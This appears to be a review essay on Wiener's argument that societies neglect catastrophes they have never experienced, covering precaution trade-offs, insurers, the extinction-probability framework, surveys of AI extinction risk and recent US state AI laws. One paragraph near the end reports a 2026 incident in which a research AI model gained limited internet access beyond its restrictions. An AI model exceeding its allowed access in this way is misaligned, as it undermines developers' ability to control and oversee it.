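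Adaptive regulation requires somebody to collect data, and businesses find it harder to invest when the rules may change. Wiener therefore recommends it where circumstances are changing quickly or new evidence is likely to settle an important question. He thinks waiting to learn is itself dangerous when a risk could end civilisation.

Benoît and Dubra argue that a run of successes can make even a rational person too confident, which is another reason to distrust experience. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal failure before the Challenger broke apart in 1986, and estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Those 24 flights were too few to show which estimate was right.

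They show that this effect is stronger when people start with little knowledge. Suppose two engineers both put the chance of failure at 1 in 100, one with evidence equivalent to 1,000 earlier trials with 10 failures, the other with evidence equivalent to 100 trials with one failure. After 100 more successes, the first engineer's estimate falls only to 1 in 110, but the second's falls to 1 in 200. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know, yet the less informed engineer will now spend less on safety. People working with a new technology can keep cutting safety spending as long as no disaster corrects them.

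Wiener's distinction is not entirely sharp, because many versions of the precautionary principle already single out irreversible harm, and societies can learn something about catastrophes that have never happened. For a laboratory accident to cause a pandemic, a germ has to escape, infect someone and spread. Farquhar and colleagues note that analysts can estimate how likely each step is from accident records and models of disease, although the results are very uncertain. The argument that societies cannot learn is therefore stronger for a strangelet, for which there are no such records, than for an engineered germ. Small accidents are useful evidence, so a badly designed penalty could make a rare catastrophe harder to foresee if it leads laboratories to hide them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may happen if reporting an accident raises a laboratory's premiums, and suggest forbidding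 such increases.

### Precautions that cause catastrophes

Wiener's main reason for limiting precaution is that it may cause another catastrophe, a concern he also raised in his 2005 review. In one of his examples, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might make the collision worse, or break the asteroid into many smaller pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A spacecraft might even bring back an alien germ. He thought it would be "ironic and mistaken" to correct the neglect of unlikely disasters while ignoring those that the correction might cause.

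Whether to try the deflection depends on how likely the asteroid is to hit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mission would turn away 90% of asteroids that are on course for the Earth, but would put 1 in 500 of those that would have missed onto a collision course. The result for two different asteroids would be:

| Chance of impact without the mission | Chance of impact with the mission |
|---|---|
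| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 340 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 480 |

The mission greatly reduces the danger from the first asteroid and roughly doubles the danger from the second. Someone who considered only the asteroid, and not the mission's own risks, would launch in both cases.

In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, Wiener and John Graham propose a way to handle trade-offs between risks. Decision-makers should first look for all the important effects of each option. They should then compare the risks on factors such as how many people each one threatens, how soon and how severely. Finally, they should innovate by looking for a risk-superior move, an option that reduces several risks at once.

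Wiener uses car airbags as an example. Early airbags saved adults but killed some children. Regulators found better options than choosing between adult and child deaths. Children could ride in the back seat, where they were safer anyway, and manufacturers could build airbags that adjust to the person in front of them.

The airbag example also shows why this will be harder for uncommons risks. Airbags killed individual children in separate crashes, so investigators had cases to study and manufacturers could test improvements. With a catastrophe, someone has to foresee the side effect before it happens. Wiener and Graham argue that government agencies are badly placed to do this because each has a narrow mission and tends to overlook harms that are another agency's responsibility. They proposed a council of risk analysts to look ahead and settle conflicts between agencies.

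An opponent of any precaution could abuse this reasoning by imagining a disaster that the precaution might cause. Wiener answers that analysts should investigate a side effect only if learning more about it could improve the decision enough to justify the cost and delay. With the asteroid, that might mean tracking it for another year before launching anything. This is sensible, but analysts already need a rough idea of how likely a side effect is to decide whether it is worth investigating.

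### Deciding without reliable probabilities

A rough estimate of a catastrophe's probability is sometimes enough to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. It is worth its cost if the annual chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. To decide, a government needs only good reason to think the chance is higher or lower than that.

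This method fails when the plausible range includes the threshold. The estimates for the shuttle differed by a factor of 1,000, and a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 would leave the government in this example with no answer. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer a very uncertain number to an unstated one, because stating it lets people see where they disagree and correct for their biases about small probabilities. Insurers' experience gives this some support. Trout finds that they have priced nuclear accidents reasonably well despite their rarity, but were unprepared for terrorism before 2001 and for the business losses from long pandemic lockdowns. They did better with dangers they had considered, even when their models were poor. But insurers can survive a bad guess and raise their prices afterwards, which nobody could do after an extinction.

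Another approach is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This favors precaution when it is harmless, but gives no guidance when the precaution could itself be catastrophic, because human extinction is then the worst outcome whether or not governments act. Under Wiener's account of risk-risk trade-offs, governments would face this problem in some of the most important cases.

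Risk-superior moves are more useful here than the airbag example suggests. If an option reduces some catastrophic risks and raises none, it makes people safer whatever the probabilities are. A large store of food, for example, would help survivors of an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, since any of these could darken the sky and ruin harvests. A government could build one without knowing which disaster was most likely, but to decide how much food to store, it would need some estimate of how likely people are to need it.

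## How the idea has been used and tested, 2017 to 2026

Scholars mostly cite Wiener's article to support the claim that people misjudge rare catastrophes. Few have examined whether this misjudgement explains why such catastrophes are neglected. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists seven works that cite the article, including one by Wiener. Their subjects range from nuclear war to moving people out of the way of disasters.

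### What other scholars take from the article

Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, survey solar storms, super-volcanoes, pandemics and AI for an audience of economists. They cite Wiener in their conclusion for the point that uncommon risks are hard to study and to raise money for. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, also cite him in their conclusion, for the claim that people's biases make it hard to appreciate how likely extinction is and how much it would destroy. Both citations support passing remarks, and neither is evidence that Wiener's article has influenced any law.

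Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think people's failure to do enough to prevent catastrophes is likely to be a tragedy of the commons, as Hardin described. They also consider blame an important reason people take care. They expect that attaching more blame to creating or hiding a catastrophic risk would help, although it might also encourage people to conceal such risks.

Their framework does bear on Wiener's claim that societies cannot learn from such events. They divide the path to extinction into three steps. A catastrophe has to happen, it has to become global, and it has to kill everyone or prevent recovery. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances of each step:

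*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

If, to use invented numbers, *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 2%, the chance of extinction is 0.2%, and halving any of the three halves it. Taking one percentage point off *c* lowers it only to 0.19%, while taking one point off *e* lowers it to 0.1%. They therefore advise governments to ask which of the three chances they can halve the most times. With a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and hard to change, so the money should go to deflection and to helping survivors. Societies have a great deal of experience of failing to prevent and contain disasters, but there has been no human extinction from which to learn about *e*. Wiener's argument is strongest for dangers that could pass through all three steps at once.

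Noy and Uher's discussion of solar storms suggests a different problem with experience. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted the telegraph service and did little other harm. In 1989 a storm about a third as powerful cut off electricity to more than 6 million people in Quebec for about nine hours. One report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a storm like that of 1859 could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for five months if it struck today and there were no spare transformers. Other researchers expect only short blackouts. If the pessimists are right, the historical record understates the danger because society has become more dependent on electricity, and someone who remembers 1989 may be more complacent than someone who has never heard of solar storms. Even a long American blackout would not be an uncommons risk, though, because the survivors could learn from it.

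### How officials explain the neglect

Among these works, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) comes closest to testing Wiener's argument. It cites him for the idea that biases lead people to misjudge unlikely disasters. From late 2019 through 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission.

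The people Nathan and Hyams interviewed talked mostly about institutions. Public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because budget-holders saw emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. International civil servants had to respond to the news and compete with other agencies for money. Governments put their own citizens first. One interviewee compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, who have time to think only about the next problem. The interviews revealed no new obstacles at the level of individuals.

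This is only weak evidence against Wiener, because people rarely notice their own biases, and an official who never thinks about a danger will not mention having overlooked it. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts and those of the interviewees. Some answers fit Wiener's account, with several interviewees saying that governments act only after a disaster. In late 2019 an epidemiologist who had advised governments predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only once something had happened, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001. Overwork and unavailability may also be hard to separate, because a busy legislator deals with whatever comes to mind.

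Pandemics are harder for Wiener's idea to explain, because the world has had many. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discusses them in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries lacked protective equipment, testing capacity and plans for a surge in patients when COVID-19 arrived. Either the earlier outbreaks were too mild or too distant to count as examples, which would be consistent with Wiener, or the problem was something other than a lack of memory.

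Leigh thinks incentives explain why extinction risks are neglected. He says that countries free ride on one another, that a company's safety research also benefits its rivals, and that most of the people who would gain from preventing extinction are not yet born, so they cannot vote, sue or pay for it. His lecture retells the story of Easter Island from Diamond's *Collapse*, one of the books Wiener reviewed in 2005, but does not cite Wiener.

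Some of Leigh's evidence shows that disregard for future people cannot fully explain the neglect of catastrophic risks. He cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated how much it would be worth spending each year to reduce the existential risk from AI. Jones's main estimate was more than 8% of GDP, even with no weight given to future generations. If that is right, people alive today are neglecting their own interests as well as their descendants'. Free riding between countries and misjudgement could each explain part of the shortfall in spending.

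### Extending the approach to AI

Wiener has since turned to AI himself. Wiener and Rowell (2025) draw lessons from climate change policy in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, an article that Duke's record of Wiener's publications lists as accepted in 2025. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Climate change is a natural comparison for Wiener because it is both a commons problem and an uncommons one.

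*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a September 2026 paper from George Washington University, uses Wiener's idea that regulation is a kind of technology, with its own benefits and risks. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. For extreme risks, it adds that regulators should first specify the extreme outcomes that concern them, then work through scenarios so that people can imagine those outcomes before they happen.

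Scenario planning directly addresses unavailability by supplying the missing example. But a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem likely, and regulators who rehearse one kind of AI disaster may overlook others. The paper also warns that companies and the technologies themselves, unlike asteroids, may react to regulation by finding ways around it. It therefore recommends planning to cope with harm as well as to prevent it, which is good advice for disasters that people would survive.

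### Do experts worry more than the public?

Wiener's suggestion that experts worry more than the public about uncommons risks is easier to test for AI than for most dangers, because researchers have asked both groups about it. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, compares the results of a study by Karger and colleagues. They asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100:

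| Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| 32 AI experts | 3% |
| 48 experts on other existential risks | 2% |
| 912 college graduates | 2% |
| 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions | 0.38% |

The AI experts gave a higher figure than the graduates, as Wiener would expect, but the gap is small and the experts disagreed widely among themselves. The experts on other risks gave the same figure as the graduates. Superforecasters' estimate was about a fifth of the graduates', so counting them as experts reverses the result. Graduates are also not typical of the public, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks. In Coleman and colleagues' later surveys, Americans and experts gave almost the same odds of extinction from all causes. Together, these results give little sign that the public's estimates of probability are lower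 than experts'.

These comparisons don't show who worries more, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may worry more than someone who puts it at 10%. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Mandel cites a 2023 survey of 305 people in technology, business, policy and research, of whom 37% were more concerned than excited about the changes they expected technology to bring by 2035, and 18% were more excited than concerned. But that survey asked about every effect of technology on daily life, so its results can't be meaningfully compared with the 73%.

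The Quinnipiac figure is still hard to reconcile with any claim that the public ignores the danger. It is less of a problem for the claim that society neglects it, because people can tell a pollster they are concerned without giving anything up. To show that people would act, a survey would have to ask how much tax they would pay to reduce the risk, or whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked. When Coleman and colleagues had people rank extinction against health care and poverty, it came near the bottom, which suggests that concern can be widespread without being strong.

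Public pressure is not always necessary. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees persuaded a senior congressional staffer to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant sum to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member of Congress did not really care about the subject. This is encouraging for small measures, but a government could hardly spend several percent of GDP without voters noticing.

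### Imagining an AI disaster

AI also allows a test of whether people take a danger more seriously once they can picture it. Mandel examined forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, forecasters expected an AI catastrophe, if one happened this century, to come in 2050. By July 2023 they expected it in 2038. Their estimate of the chance that AI would be the cause of any global catastrophe rose from 20% to 30% before the release to between 30% and 50% afterward. The equivalent forecast for nuclear war changed much less, even though Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

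Both AI forecasts assume that a catastrophe happens, so neither shows that people thought a catastrophe had become more likely. The forecasts for different causes are also hard to reconcile, since the July 2023 figures for AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, climate and nanotechnology added up to 109%. Even so, the forecasters clearly came to see AI as a more important danger without a disaster to prompt them. This fits the idea that people respond to what they can imagine. But ChatGPT was also evidence that AI was advancing quickly, so even a forecaster with a perfect memory and no biases should have responded to it.

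The incidents of 2026 raise the same difficulty. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Such an incident makes it easier to picture an AI system getting past its restrictions, but it is also a reason to think that this could happen again. The Quinnipiac poll is from the same month, but a single poll cannot show whether the incident changed anyone's mind. Researchers would need answers to the same question from before and after the incident, preferably also from people who had not heard the news.

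### Laws before a catastrophe

American states have begun to regulate the most advanced AI without waiting for a catastrophe. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois governor signed that law in July, before the September incident at OpenAI.

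The laws are evidence against any strong version of Wiener's thesis that says legislators would do nothing about a danger that has never materialised. Their timing is precautionary, but they look more like adaptive regulation in content because they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing and report what goes wrong. These requirements will help mainly if AI causes small accidents before large ones. The Illinois audits are closer to what Wiener recommends, since an auditor can find a weakness before it causes harm, although the weakness may still go unfixed.

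The penalties will do little to overcome underdeterrence. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. A company might still comply to protect its reputation, but it would not delay a profitable product to avoid a fine of this size.

### Could expecting extinction make people do less?

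Wiener's account suggests that people would do more to prevent extinction if they took the risk seriously. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that taking it seriously might lead people to do less. People who think they may not live to enjoy the future have less reason to save for it, and the same should be true of people who think humanity may not survive.

Their model assumes that each year a person has a chance *m* of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a chance *M* of dying out. Someone who cares only about themselves values a benefit next year at (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) of what it would be worth today, because that is their chance of being alive to receive it. Both risks reduce the value in the same way. For someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, *m* drops out if births replace deaths, because the family will still be there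 to benefit after the person dies. The value is then 1 − *M*, since extinction would leave no descendants to benefit.

If people believe that the annual chance of extinction is 0.1%, a benefit to their descendants in 50 years is worth about 95% of the same benefit today. If they believe it is 1%, the benefit is worth about 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger, the weaker the incentive to invest in preventing it. They propose this alongside the familiar explanation that people dismiss unprecedented dangers, which is close to Wiener's unavailability. Their own explanation applies to people who think about extinction, whereas unavailability applies to those who do not.

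They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will work, but it is larger than they suggest. A selfish person in their model who has a 2% annual chance of dying from ordinary causes can expect about 50 more years of life if there is no danger of extinction. An annual extinction risk of 0.1% reduces this to about 48 years, and a risk of 1% reduces it to about 34. Permanently removing the danger would therefore add about 2 years of expected life in the first case and 16 in the second. This person would value the remedy far more under the greater danger, even though that danger also makes them more impatient about almost everything else.

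The paradox is more convincing when a precaution deals with only one danger among several. Someone who expects an engineered plague to end humanity within 20 years has little reason to pay for an asteroid defence that will take 30 years to build. The paradox may also apply to people who think nothing can be done. Growiec and Prettner speculate that warnings will help only if they come with a measure people believe in.

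For most people the effect is probably small. The typical American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5%, or roughly 0.05% a year. Growiec and Prettner note that economists' models of whole economies usually assume that people discount the future by around 5% a year for all reasons combined. Adding 0.05 percentage points to that would reduce the value of a benefit 50 years away by only about 2.5%. The effect would be large only for people who expect extinction within decades, and Growiec and Prettner provide no data with their model on whether such people are less willing to pay to prevent it.
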